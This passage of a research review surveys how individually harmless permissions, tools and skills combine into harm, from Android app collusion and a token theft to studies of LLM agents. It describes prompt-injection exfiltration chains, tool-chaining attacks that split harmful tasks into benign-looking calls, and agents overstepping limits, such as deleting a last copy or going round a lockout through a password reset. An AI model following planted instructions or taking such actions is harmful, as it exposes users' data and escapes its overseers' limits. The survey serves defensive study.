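Android gave researchers a large number of apps to search for harmful combinations. Each app has its own permissions, such as access to the user's location or the right to send text messages. Apps also pass one another messages called intents. An app that has permission to read the location but not to send texts can therefore pass the location to an app that has permission only to send texts. Together they can text the user's location to someone else, which neither could do alone.

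According to Wang and colleagues, COVERT was the first system to analyze such permission leaks across combinations of apps. It examined each app once and extracted a model of the app's permissions and the messages the app could send or receive. A formal model checker then searched the combined models for ways one app could use another's permissions. COVERT's developers ran it on more than 500 real apps and found leaks in groups of popular ones. However, model checking takes so much computation that a whole app market was hard to cover.

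In *MR-Droid*, Liu, Cai and colleagues analyzed apps in less depth so that they could work at market scale. They took 11,996 popular free apps, up to 500 from each of 24 categories on Google Play, and extracted every point at which an app sends or accepts messages. They sorted these points by the kind of message, which let them match senders with receivers without comparing every app with every other. They found 12,986,254 pairs of apps with at least one link. They then scored each pair by whether its links carried data, whether they passed on a permission, and how closely the two apps were connected. The full analysis took less than 25 hours on 15 machines.

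Analyzing apps in pairs sharply reduced the number of alarms. An earlier tool that examined apps singly had reported more than 97% of them as vulnerable, which gave reviewers almost no help in deciding where to start. For collusion, the researchers' term for this pooling of permissions, MR-Droid rated six pairs as high risk and 169 as medium. Manual inspection confirmed all six high-risk pairs but only 14 of the medium-risk ones, so about 92% of the medium-risk alarms were false. Among individual apps rated as high risk for intercepted or forged messages, inspectors confirmed 70% to 100% in most categories. The team traced most of the false alarms at this level to messages whose details the program could not determine. To be safe, it matched these messages with every possible receiver.

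The study gives little evidence about what it missed. Inspectors checked ten of the nearly 13 million low-risk app pairs and found no collusion, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The analysis also covers only pairs, so it would miss harm that requires three apps.

The confirmed cases show that "collusion" between apps need not imply bad intent. A book reader with at least ten million installs had no permission to scan the local network, so it used a small companion app from the same developer that did. The developer may simply have divided the features that way. In a more troubling case, a document-sharing app passed the user's name, email address and password to a second app from the same company without the user's knowledge. Both pairs went beyond what the user had approved for either app, and reviewing each app's permissions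 separately would not have caught either pair.

### One vendor's tokens and hundreds of customers

A token theft in August 2025 showed how one connected program can expose the data of many companies. Salesloft, a sales software company, ran a website chat product called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of accounts, sales and support cases, and each connection relied on a standing token. Attackers obtained these tokens and used them from about 8 to 18 August to query customers' Salesforce systems and export the results in bulk. The tokens were valid and allowed these queries, so Salesforce accepted the queries as it would have from Drift.

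Google's Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They searched the exported data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers do put such credentials in support tickets, so the attackers could reach systems that Drift had never been connected to. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google later advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as compromised.

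On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed the product from its app marketplace. Revocation ended that access for every customer at once, which is an advantage of tokens over shared passwords. The attackers still had the exported records, so each organization had to find and replace any secrets in them. Because the attackers had the tokens, they could call the endpoints directly and did not need to manipulate Drift's chatbot.

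### What agents inherit and what they change

Retries by agents multiply load just as retries by other callers do. If an agent calling the shop's gateway also makes three attempts, one request can produce 243 database queries instead of 81. Retries can also overload the server that runs the model. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a metastable collapse in such a server, sustained by callers that retried after a timeout. A stolen token works the same way whether it was issued for a chat product, a nightly archiving program or an agent.

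Agents change how the decision to retry is made. A conventional program has a retry limit that a reviewer can find in its code, whereas an agent's model decides after each result whether to call again, and the program around it may set no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports on a scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops of this kind. The scan produced 74 potential findings, 47 of which involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template, the model's output determined whether the loop continued, and the number of calls had no cap. The low total suggests that most projects have some limit, though a source-code scanner finds only the patterns it was built to recognize.

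An agent can keep calling a tool even when the tool's replies are accurate. In one test, *OverServe* (2026) gave an agent a tool that truthfully reported whether some records had been reconciled. The agent called the tool once per run when the data weren't changing. When other programs kept updating the data, it called the tool 36 times and stopped only because it reached its limit of 40 turns. *OverServe* designed the tool and the prompt to provoke this behaviour and ran only a few trials, so the result shows that such a loop can happen, but not how often. Nordic APIs warns that unlimited retries could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but offers no measured case.

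Retrying an operation that changes something raises a different problem, because the caller can't tell after a timeout whether the first attempt went through. A second attempt at a payment may charge the customer twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with both attempts so that the server performs the operation only once. A programmer writes that rule into the code, where the wording of a prompt can't affect it, but an agent has to apply it correctly each time. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models on simulated software tasks in which a call had timed out and the prompt contained both a valid key and an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose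 correctly all 40 times. The study used only four tasks, all synthetic.

An agent's failed attempts also stay in its context and can affect its later choices. In the mathematical model in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), keeping these attempts in context makes further errors more likely, and clearing them before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed. An agent may also respond to a failure by trying another route. This is the larger change for security, because the new route may use an endpoint nobody expected the task to involve.

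On Android, the operating system delivers messages according to rules that each app declares in advance, so researchers could at least list the possible links before anyone used them. Wang and colleagues note that in an agent a language model does this job, and that its behaviour varies with the prompt and the model. Researchers can still compute the set of reachable combinations, as they can for apps, but nobody has to write code to make the connections. If the assistant in the password-reset example is locked out of the customer database halfway through a legitimate task, it may request the reset, read the link in the mailbox and carry on, because that is the shortest way to finish the report.

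## Surveys of how often published tools can combine into harm

Agents get many of their tools from public catalogues, so researchers can count how many of those tools would fit into a harmful chain, much as MR-Droid did for Android apps. Several academic teams and security vendors have done this since 2025. Their results range from a fraction of 1% of servers to half of the servers that can send data out, mostly because they counted different things, such as tools with risky descriptions or tools that worked when called. Two teams also tested whether a model would make the harmful calls.

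### A leak in three stages

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched public MCP servers for tools that could be combined to leak private data. They divide the attack into three stages: an agent reads outside text containing planted instructions, collects private data such as local files or chat history, and sends that data to the attacker.

In their example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference. One post contains instructions, disguised as a routine check, to open a configuration file and email its contents to the attacker's address. The file holds the keys to the user's other services. If the host runs calls without asking for approval, the user sees only the search results. The attacker needs a place to publish text that the agent will read and an address to receive the data, but doesn't have to control a server or know which tools the user has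 connected.

Zhao and colleagues name two root causes. The first is a lack of isolation between context and tools, so text returned by one tool can influence calls to any other. The second is that nothing enforces least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. A user who asks for posts about a conference doesn't need the file reader or the mail sender, but both remain available throughout. The team blames the protocol's security assumptions rather than the models, although their own tests suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

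### From 12,230 tools to 1,062

Zhao and colleagues collected servers from two public catalogues and a list on GitHub. They intended to run the servers, so they kept only those that a user can download and start with a standard command, which left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model used each tool's description and inputs to label whether the tool could read outside text, reach private data or send data out. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

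This stage identified 5,666 tools (46% of the total) as potentially risky. The team then had Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, call each of them. Where possible, they used fake secrets and marked text so the logs would show whether the tool had read or sent them. Only 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) passed this test.

Not all of the other 4,604 tools were false alarms. About 30% of the servers required accounts the team could not easily open, for example because registration needed a credit card. Others depended on databases or other software that was costly to set up, and several did not run reliably. A mail tool that fails because the tester has no login will work for a customer who has one, so 8.7% is probably an underestimate for this sample. The reviewers also saw the language model's reasoning before judging each label and spent an average of 21 seconds per tool at the first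 stage, so they may have agreed with the model too readily.

The 1,062 tools belong to 370 servers, or 27.2% of those examined. A server counts if it has just one tool that could serve in one stage of the leak. Only two servers, about 0.15%, had confirmed tools for all three stages. To complete the leak with any of the other 368, an attacker would need the user to have connected something else as well.

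The three kinds of tool also tend to be on different kinds of server. The team confirmed that 37% of communication and email servers have a tool that can send data out, 29% of development servers have one that reaches private data, and 28% of social media servers have one that reads outside text. A developer who connects one server of each kind, an ordinary set of office tools, may have a complete leak chain.

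### How often the assembled chains worked

Zhao and colleagues tested whether such chains work in practice by building ten from popular servers. They planted instructions in a web page or message, gave Cursor a routine request to read it, and checked whether private data reached the intended address. They ran each chain ten times with Cursor's default choice of model and approval prompts switched off.

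The team emphasizes that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials overall. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file through Gmail, worked in eight of its ten trials. A chain within a single Microsoft 365 server, which read one email and then listed and sent others, worked in three. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The team suggests that attacks succeed more often when the tools are related. If so, real users may be more exposed than they would be with randomly selected tools, because people tend to connect tools they use together.

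Another test ran the web, file and Gmail chain with seven model settings, five host applications and three wordings of the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted the attack in all 75 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 trials, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. These are 2025 models, and the attacker did not adapt the wording to their refusals. Even for this fixed attack, the true success rate against a model that resisted all 75 trials could still be almost 4%.

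Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the model and that each model behaves similarly in different hosts. The second conclusion doesn't fit their results for GPT-4.1, which leaked the data in nine of 15 trials in OpenAI's Codex but in three of 60 in the other four hosts. A company therefore can't assume that a model which resisted an attack in one application will resist it in another.

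### Pairs of skills that are safe alone

Wang and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users install to extend what an agent can do. They tried to download all 5,128 skills listed in ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. The 286 failures they logged had technical causes unrelated to what the skills did, but they did not log the rest.

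The measurement system, SkillReact, searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. It then checks for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out, which together count as possible data theft. It found a complete forbidden combination in 869 individual skills. The other 651 passed and form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flags a pair if the two skills together have a forbidden combination that neither has alone.

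| Stage | Count | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of individually safe skills | 211,575 | 100% |
| Pairs the scanner flagged | 47,075 | 22.25% |
| Matches between a pair and a forbidden combination | 78,878 | not applicable |
| Matches projected to be real after the audit | about 14,356 | at most 6.78% |
| Pairs projected to be risky | about 8,567 | 4.05% |

The scanner overcounts because its developers designed it to miss as little as possible. A web address in a skill's code counts as the ability to send data, and a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can count as access to credentials. There are more matches than flagged pairs because one pair can match several of the ten combinations. For example, two skills that together can access credentials, read files and send data match three.

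The team drew 20 matches for each combination, 200 in all. Two language models judged each match, and a human auditor made the final decision after seeing their judgements. The auditor upheld a match only if the capabilities were real and the harm was plausible, and 39 of the 200 passed. Because some combinations are far more common than others, the team weighted each combination's result by its share of all matches. Data theft made up 42.7% of all matches, but the auditor upheld only two of the 20 sampled. The weighted share of upheld matches was 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

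Applying 18.2% to the 78,878 matches gives about 14,356 real ones. The number of risky pairs depends on how these are distributed. If each belonged to a different pair, 6.78% of all pairs would be risky, which is the maximum under this estimate. If each pair's matches were either all real or all false, the share would be 18.2% of 22.25%, or 4.05%. It could be lower still if the real matches are concentrated in pairs that have several. If the share is 4.05%, the raw figure of 22.25% overstates the risk more than fivefold.

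The correction is uncertain. If the auditor had upheld four of the 20 data-theft matches instead of two, the weighted share would have risen from 18.2% to about 22.5%. There was only one auditor, who never overruled the two models when they agreed. The audit also sampled only flagged pairs, so it doesn't show how many risky pairs the scanner missed. The study did not cover combinations that need three skills.

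Although only 4% of pairs are risky, someone who installs many skills may end up with one. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a random selection of ten from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. Some selections would contain none, because a few skills with broad capabilities may account for many of the risky pairs.

### Whether models act on the combinations

A risky pair does harm only if a model uses it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would, mostly with the "dropper" combination, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. With approval prompts off, they gave models the text of real pairs of skills, asked them directly to download and run a file, and recorded which commands the models issued.

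The results depended heavily on the model. In a controlled run with nine trials per model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 issued the full chain every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. The team also tested six models from other developers, but these had no tools to call, so it only checked whether their written answers complied. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3.6-plus complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max did so in one.

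The team then tested the six models from other developers with the same request, changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with the dropper pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The risky combination therefore did not make compliance more likely in this test. The request was explicitly harmful, and the models could answer it without any skill. The team did not repeat this control with Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear whether the skills affected the strongest result.

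Wang and colleagues also ran 81 trials in which the models saw only short descriptions of the capabilities. Sonnet 4.6 attempted forbidden calls most often of the models, in ten of its 27 trials. When it saw the full text of real skills, across a wider set of combinations and prompts, it attempted none in 80 trials. A model that refuses forbidden calls with one set of prompts and tools may therefore attempt them with another.

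Of the 81 trials, 27 included planted instructions, and none of those 27 produced a forbidden call. Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 36 of 100 trials with planted text, but they used different models, tools and wordings. The two studies are not enough to establish a general rate at which possible chains are completed.

### Vendors' counts of risky combinations

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, analyzed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Each of these servers would meet the leak condition on its own.

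The corresponding figure in the census by Zhao and colleagues is about 2%, or two of the 96 servers with a confirmed sending tool. Noma studied popular servers in use at organizations, which may have more features than the average server in a public catalogue. Zhao and colleagues required each tool to work in a live test, and many of the servers they could not test properly need an account with an outside service, as business software usually does. The true figure for business servers could plausibly be anywhere between the two figures.

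Noma also counted capabilities that can do damage without a leak. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), 60% of the servers and 57% of the skills can change state or data, and one in four popular servers can run any code it is given. In one of the five risky combinations Noma describes, an agent with broad permissions and little supervision causes destruction by mistake, without an attacker. The census and the audited skill pairs largely leave out such accidents because they concentrate on theft and the misuse of programs.

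Rapid7, another security vendor, examined the tools of MCP servers it could get to run and reached a milder conclusion. It found that most servers were low risk individually and that arbitrary code execution was the least common capability. The risk grew when tools were combined, for example when one fetched web content and another wrote files. Rapid7 gives no sample size or percentages in its summary, so its findings are hard to compare with Noma's figure of one in four. The findings may differ because the vendors examined different servers or defined code execution differently.

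### Flaws inside single servers

These counts rely on tools doing roughly what their descriptions say. Akamai, which sells network security, used an automated, AI-supported tool to review how about 300 official MCP servers connect to the systems behind them. Akamai reported vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS.

The Doris server checked database queries before running them, but it did not check the field for the database's name. An attacker could put commands in that field and the database would run them. The Pinot server accepted queries from anyone who could reach it over the network, and checked only that each one began with the word that marks a read request. Alibaba's server also gave out information about the structure of database tables without requiring a login. Apache fixed the Doris flaw, and the Pinot server gained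 a login option, which made its remaining flaw less severe. Alibaba declined to change its server.

These flaws don't require a combination of tools, but they make combinations more dangerous than the tools' ratings imply. A reviewer who read the description of the Doris query tool would not expect text in the database field to run as a command. Akamai calls the three cases representative but gives no overall rate, and three reported projects in a review of about 300 servers are not enough to estimate one.

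Automated reviews of this kind can produce many false alarms. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a sweep of more than 19,000 server repositories by the security company Trend Micro, in which 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that an AI system identified were exploitable. The sweep was for faults in code rather than risky pairs, but as with the skills, a raw count would have greatly overstated the problem.

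### Keys within reach of a chain

The damage from a completed chain also depends on what private data the agent can reach. Skverer (2025) studied this in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* for Astrix, which sells credential management. Astrix found 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model read the introductory file of each. About 30% turned out not to be real servers.

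Of the real ones, 88% required credentials. About 53% used static keys or access tokens, which tend to stay valid for a long time and which administrators rarely replace. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without sharing a password. The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%, so the true share of static keys could be considerably higher. Skverer acknowledges that the model had difficulty with some of these questions. Astrix released a key-storage tool alongside the study, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

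Among servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Users often store these settings in a configuration file, and ordinary tools can read both the variables and the file. One of the ten chains that Zhao and colleagues tested used a tool to print environment variables, then posted them to Slack, and it worked in two of ten trials. If a chain exposes a static key, the attacker can keep using it after the agent's session ends, until somebody replaces it.

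### From public catalogues to a company's agent

A public catalogue is a poor guide to what companies use, because it counts a server with ten users the same as one with a million and omits servers that companies wrote for themselves. The census by Zhao and colleagues also excluded servers that run only on a vendor's machines, because the team needed copies it could start itself. The audited skills came from one registry, and companies may allow few of them.

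The census can still show how the risk grows as a user connects more servers. Suppose that somebody picks n servers at random from those examined. The chance that they include all three kinds of tool needed for the leak is approximately

1 − (0.907ⁿ + 0.885ⁿ + 0.929ⁿ) + (0.795ⁿ + 0.839ⁿ + 0.818ⁿ) − 0.729ⁿ

The first bracket contains the chances that one particular kind is missing, and the other terms correct for cases in which two or three are missing. The chance of having all three kinds is about 1% with three servers, 4% with five, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. Real users don't choose servers at random, and someone who connects a browser, a file system and a mailbox may have all three kinds with only three servers.

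Pynt, a security vendor, gives a much higher figure, estimating that 52% of three-server systems are at high risk. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that Pynt's estimates rise from 36% for two servers to about 92% for ten. Pynt's criterion requires two risky traits rather than three kinds of tool, which probably explains part of the difference. Pynt has not disclosed the formula behind its estimates, so outsiders can't check them.

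All of these figures describe what an agent could do with its tools. In practice, a person may have to approve each call, or the service may refuse it because the token's scope is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues ran their chains without approval prompts. To show that this is realistic, they cite usage statistics from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users let the agent run without approving its actions, rising to more than 40% as users gain experience.

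## Controlled experiments on chains of harmless calls

Surveys can count the harmful chains an agent's tools would allow, but most don't test whether an agent would complete one. Several teams have tested this by placing agents in simulated offices, banks and shops and leading them towards harm one call at a time. The attacks' success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, what the attacker knows and what the team counts as success.

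Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC) is an early experiment of this kind, and later teams have copied it or used it for comparison. Li, He and colleagues first described it in *STAC* in September 2025 and have since revised the paper. They report that the attacker succeeded in 91.2% of cases, averaged over eight models, but much of that rate has little to do with chaining.

### How STAC builds and tests a chain

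In the paper's main example, an attacker who wants to destroy a patent application talks to the agent as an ordinary user, perhaps through a stolen or shared account. The attacker first asks the agent to compress the document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains the same text, and finally to delete all archives to free up disk space. The first two calls are ordinary housekeeping, and the third often would be too, but here it destroys the only remaining copy. A closure can't represent this last-copy problem.

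A program with five language-model components produces such cases automatically. The Generator receives a description of the environment, its tools and a type of failure, and plans two to six calls that end in harm. The Verifier runs each call in the environment, checks the result and, if the call fails, changes the arguments, the order or the tools. The Prompt Writer then writes a plausible user request for each verified call except the last. These requests, the calls and their results form a conversation history.

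The agent under test then receives this history as if it had made the earlier calls, and the Planner, playing the user, tries to get it to make the final call. The Planner has up to three attempts and adapts each one to the agent's previous reply. A Judge scores the agent's progress towards the final call from −3 to 3, and only a 3 counts as success. GPT-4.1 filled every role except that of Prompt Writer.

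The team produced 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work, and ran them on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The attack success rate, the share of cases the study scored as reaching the harmful goal, exceeded 90% for seven of the eight models, including GPT-4.1 at 93.4%. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, but Li and colleagues attribute this to limited ability rather than caution, because the model refused in at most 3.1% of cases.

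### How much the chain adds

STAC requires only the calls before the last to be harmless. The last call may be plainly harmful on its own, so a check on that single call could stop the attack. In the archive example, the last call is also harmless on its own, but the method does not guarantee this.

Li and colleagues tested how much the earlier calls mattered by leaving them out. In 390 cases from the four most complex environments, a single request for the final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The models would therefore have done most of the damage if asked directly. Similarly, in SkillReact's tests, most models complied with a harmful request whether or not the risky skills were installed.

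Part of the remaining 22-point gap may come from repeated attempts rather than from the chain. The single request had one attempt, while the full method had up to three. In the main experiment, the mean success rate rose from 80.0% on the first attempt to 91.2% on the third.

The tested agent also never chose the earlier calls. The experiment measures whether a model will take one more step after a history in which it appears to have cooperated. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example if an agent framework accepts old message logs as context. An attacker who can't forge the history has to get the agent to make every call, and some attempts would presumably fail. If an agent agreed to each of four preliminary requests 95% of the time, 81% of chains would reach the final call.

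The attacker could also see every tool definition and the environment's data and starting state, but not the model's weights or system prompt. An attacker with this access resembles a security team testing its own product, or an insider, more than a stranger who plants text in an email. The researchers left attacks that use planted text to future work.

Two choices in the scoring could also have raised the rates. The benchmark includes only chains that the Verifier managed to execute, and GPT-4.1 judged attacks that GPT-4.1 had planned. Li and colleagues acknowledge both points and list human checking of the scores as a next step. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

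### The test on live MCP servers

A smaller experiment removed some of the attacker's advantages. Li and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to two real MCP servers, one for files and one for controlling a web browser. The attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest through tool calls. The attack succeeded in 35.5% of cases with chains that the system had prepared and verified beforehand, and in 12.5% when the Planner had to improvise from the goal alone.

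Preparation almost tripled the success rate, which is better evidence for chaining than the comparison in the simulated environments. But the test covered only 32 tasks and one model. The 35.5% figure matches 11 out of 31 but no whole number out of 32, so one task may have dropped out. On those numbers, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 55% for prepared chains and about 4% to 29% for improvised attacks.

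Li and colleagues treat the live result as an approximate lower bound for realistic attacks by outsiders. That seems to overstate how widely the result applies, since the attacker still spoke to the agent as its user. An outsider who can only send the user an invitation or an email has less control over the conversation.

### AgentLAB's longer conversations

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted STAC's method for newer models and longer conversations. Their attacker has up to 20 turns to steer the agent through the chain call by call, and rewrites a request when progress stalls. They compared this with persuasion, in which the attacker uses personas and invented circumstances to talk the agent into the whole harmful task. They also tried two defences: a safety reminder in the system prompt, and Llama Guard, a separate model that screens the user's messages.

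| Model | Persuasion | Tool chaining | Chaining with reminder | Chaining with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Chaining worked better than persuasion on every model, and the gap was widest for the models that resisted persuasion best. Persuasion was limited to seven turns, however, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed planted instructions in AgentLAB's injection test, yet chaining succeeded against it in 73.3% of cases. Resistance to planted instructions evidently does not protect a model against a user who splits a harmful task into smaller requests.

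AgentLAB also provides some evidence that models would not have complied without chaining. Jiang and colleagues included a harmful task only after confirming that GPT-5.1 consistently refused to carry it out. The same model completed 94.6% of the chained attacks, so dividing the task into smaller requests seems to have made a large difference, at least for GPT-5.1.

### Defences written into the prompt

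The easiest defence is to add instructions to the agent's system prompt, which requires no new software. Li and colleagues tested five versions on GPT-4.1. The reasoning prompt makes the model list who might be affected by a call, and weigh the harms and benefits, before it acts. The summary prompt makes it restate the user's goal over the whole conversation. A third prompt lists ten common types of failure to avoid. Spotlighting replaces the spaces in the user's messages with a special character, so that the model can distinguish those messages from its operator's instructions. ToolShield adds safety guidelines that it derives from earlier attacks in the same environments.

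| Defence | Success by first attempt | By second | By third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| List of failures | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Summary | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The reasoning prompt lowered the success rate by 28.8 points at the first attempt, but by only 6.7 points at the third. With this prompt, the model's refusal rate fell from 29.8% to 5.8% over the three turns, as the Planner found requests that the model would accept. ToolShield remained more effective, still lowering the success rate by 15.3 points at the third attempt. However, it had learned from attacks on the same environments in which the team tested it, an advantage that a company deploying a new agent would not have.

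The four other prompts lowered the final success rate somewhat more on Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small and Llama-3.3-70B than on GPT-4.1, but it stayed between 74.3% and 92.5% with every prompt. The reasoning prompt's early benefit, however, was smaller on these models, perhaps because they are worse at reasoning about consequences.

Surprisingly, when Li and colleagues showed the Planner the exact text of the defence and told it to find a way around, the attack's final success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The informed Planner gave up the natural build-up of the conversation and tried hypothetical or academic framings, which gave GPT-4.1 new reasons to refuse. Elsewhere the team describes this informed attacker as eroding every prompt-based defence, but the uninformed one succeeded more often. A better attacker could presumably use the knowledge and still keep the build-up.

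AgentLAB's safety reminder had similar limits. It cut the success rate of persuasion attacks on GPT-5.1 from 59.8% to 20.7%, but that of chaining attacks only from 94.6% to 75.7%. A reminder helps most when a request looks unsafe, and most chained requests don't. Llama Guard did better than the reminder against chaining on all six models, but still let through between 46.7% and 66.5% of the attacks.

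### Targets, endorsements and advice

In STAC and AgentLAB, the user wants to do harm. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the output of one installed skill affects what an agent does with the next. Its benchmark, SCR-Bench, posted in June 2026, covers three mechanisms and counts a trial as harmful only if something changes in a simulated environment, not if the model merely describes a risky action.

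In the first mechanism, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. A read-only skill might list accounts or devices, and a second skill might change their settings. Xie and colleagues built 150 such pairs and ran them on nine models. Under the neutral wording, the agent received an ordinary request that did not tell it to combine the skills in a harmful way. It acted harmfully in 33.6% of trials when it had both skills, compared with 1.4% when it had only the acting skill and 0% when it had only the finding skill.

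A trial succeeds only if the first skill finds a target and the second changes that same target, so an agent with one skill can hardly succeed. This makes the contrast with the single skills less informative than it looks. The differences between models are very large and more informative.

The second mechanism is trust. The agent can install a harmful skill, and in half of the conditions a review skill has first given a favourable security assessment. Across five models, this endorsement raised the mean rate of harmful installations from 1.1% to 83.9%. Xie and colleagues report rates above 96.5% on four of the five models in their abstract, but above 83.89% on most models in their introduction. Both statements are true, but 83.89% is the mean of all five models, which is lowered by Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 25.2%.

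In the third mechanism, the agent mistakes advice for approval. To test this, the team has an agent decide whether to approve a risky request in an area such as finance, privacy or human resources, and varies what the agent reads beforehand. The conditions in the table are unrelated text, an ordinary description of the task, and strong advice, but not formal approval, from another skill.

| Model | Acted on the target it found | Installed after endorsement | Approved after unrelated text | Approved after task description | Approved after strong advice |
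|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | not tested | 2.9% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | not tested | 26.9% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
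| Kimi-K2 | not tested | not tested | 47.3% | 81.9% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | not tested | 10.5% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | not tested | 20.1% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Mean | 33.6% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 34.0% |

Xie and colleagues emphasize the rise in risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. But in the 27.0% condition, the agent had read an ordinary description of the task and no other skill had given any advice, so the rise can't show that the agent mistook advice for approval. Comparing the task description with the strong advice is a fairer test of that claim, and the mean rises by 7 points in that comparison.

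The team also tested a skill that reported findings without recommending anything, using the 52 cases that met a stricter audit. The approval rate was 18.4%, compared with 14.6% after unrelated text and 35.1% after the task description. Findings alone seem to do little harm. A company that lets one agent write reports for another might therefore reduce the risk by limiting the reports to findings, though 52 cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

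No model did well on everything. Under the neutral wording, Claude Opus 4.5 never acted on a target it had found. But it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials that included an endorsement. A company that tested only the first mechanism would have considered the model safe.

### Path risk

Xie and colleagues express the risk of a single path through an agent's skills as

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. Suppose that the assistant with the mailbox, reset and export endpoints takes over the administrator's account in 50 of every 1,000 sessions, and that 20 of those 50 sessions end in a bulk export. Then a is 0.05, q is 0.4 and r is 0.02. A closure only determines whether such a path exists. The formula adds how often it does damage, and it separates two kinds of remedy. A company can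 make the agent less likely to start down the path, or it can make the later steps less likely to succeed.

The benchmark measures only r, but one of its conditions allows a rough estimate of a and q. In a second version of the target-finding test, the request included an instruction to use both skills, so a should be close to 1 and the success rate should approximate q. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 41.9% of these trials and in 30.0% under the neutral wording. This suggests that q is about 0.42 and that the model took the path about 72% of the time without being told to. The nine models averaged 35.9% success under the explicit wording, only slightly more than under the neutral wording, so most models that would complete the harmful combination evidently needed no instruction to do so.

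For an agent with N possible paths of average risk r, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one does harm as

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With a risk of one in a thousand per path and 500 paths, R is about 39%. Xie and colleagues treat the paths as independent for convenience, without claiming that real failures are. A model that refuses one harmful path will probably refuse similar ones, so its failures will tend to cluster and the true figure should be lower.

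### Rates on 2026 models

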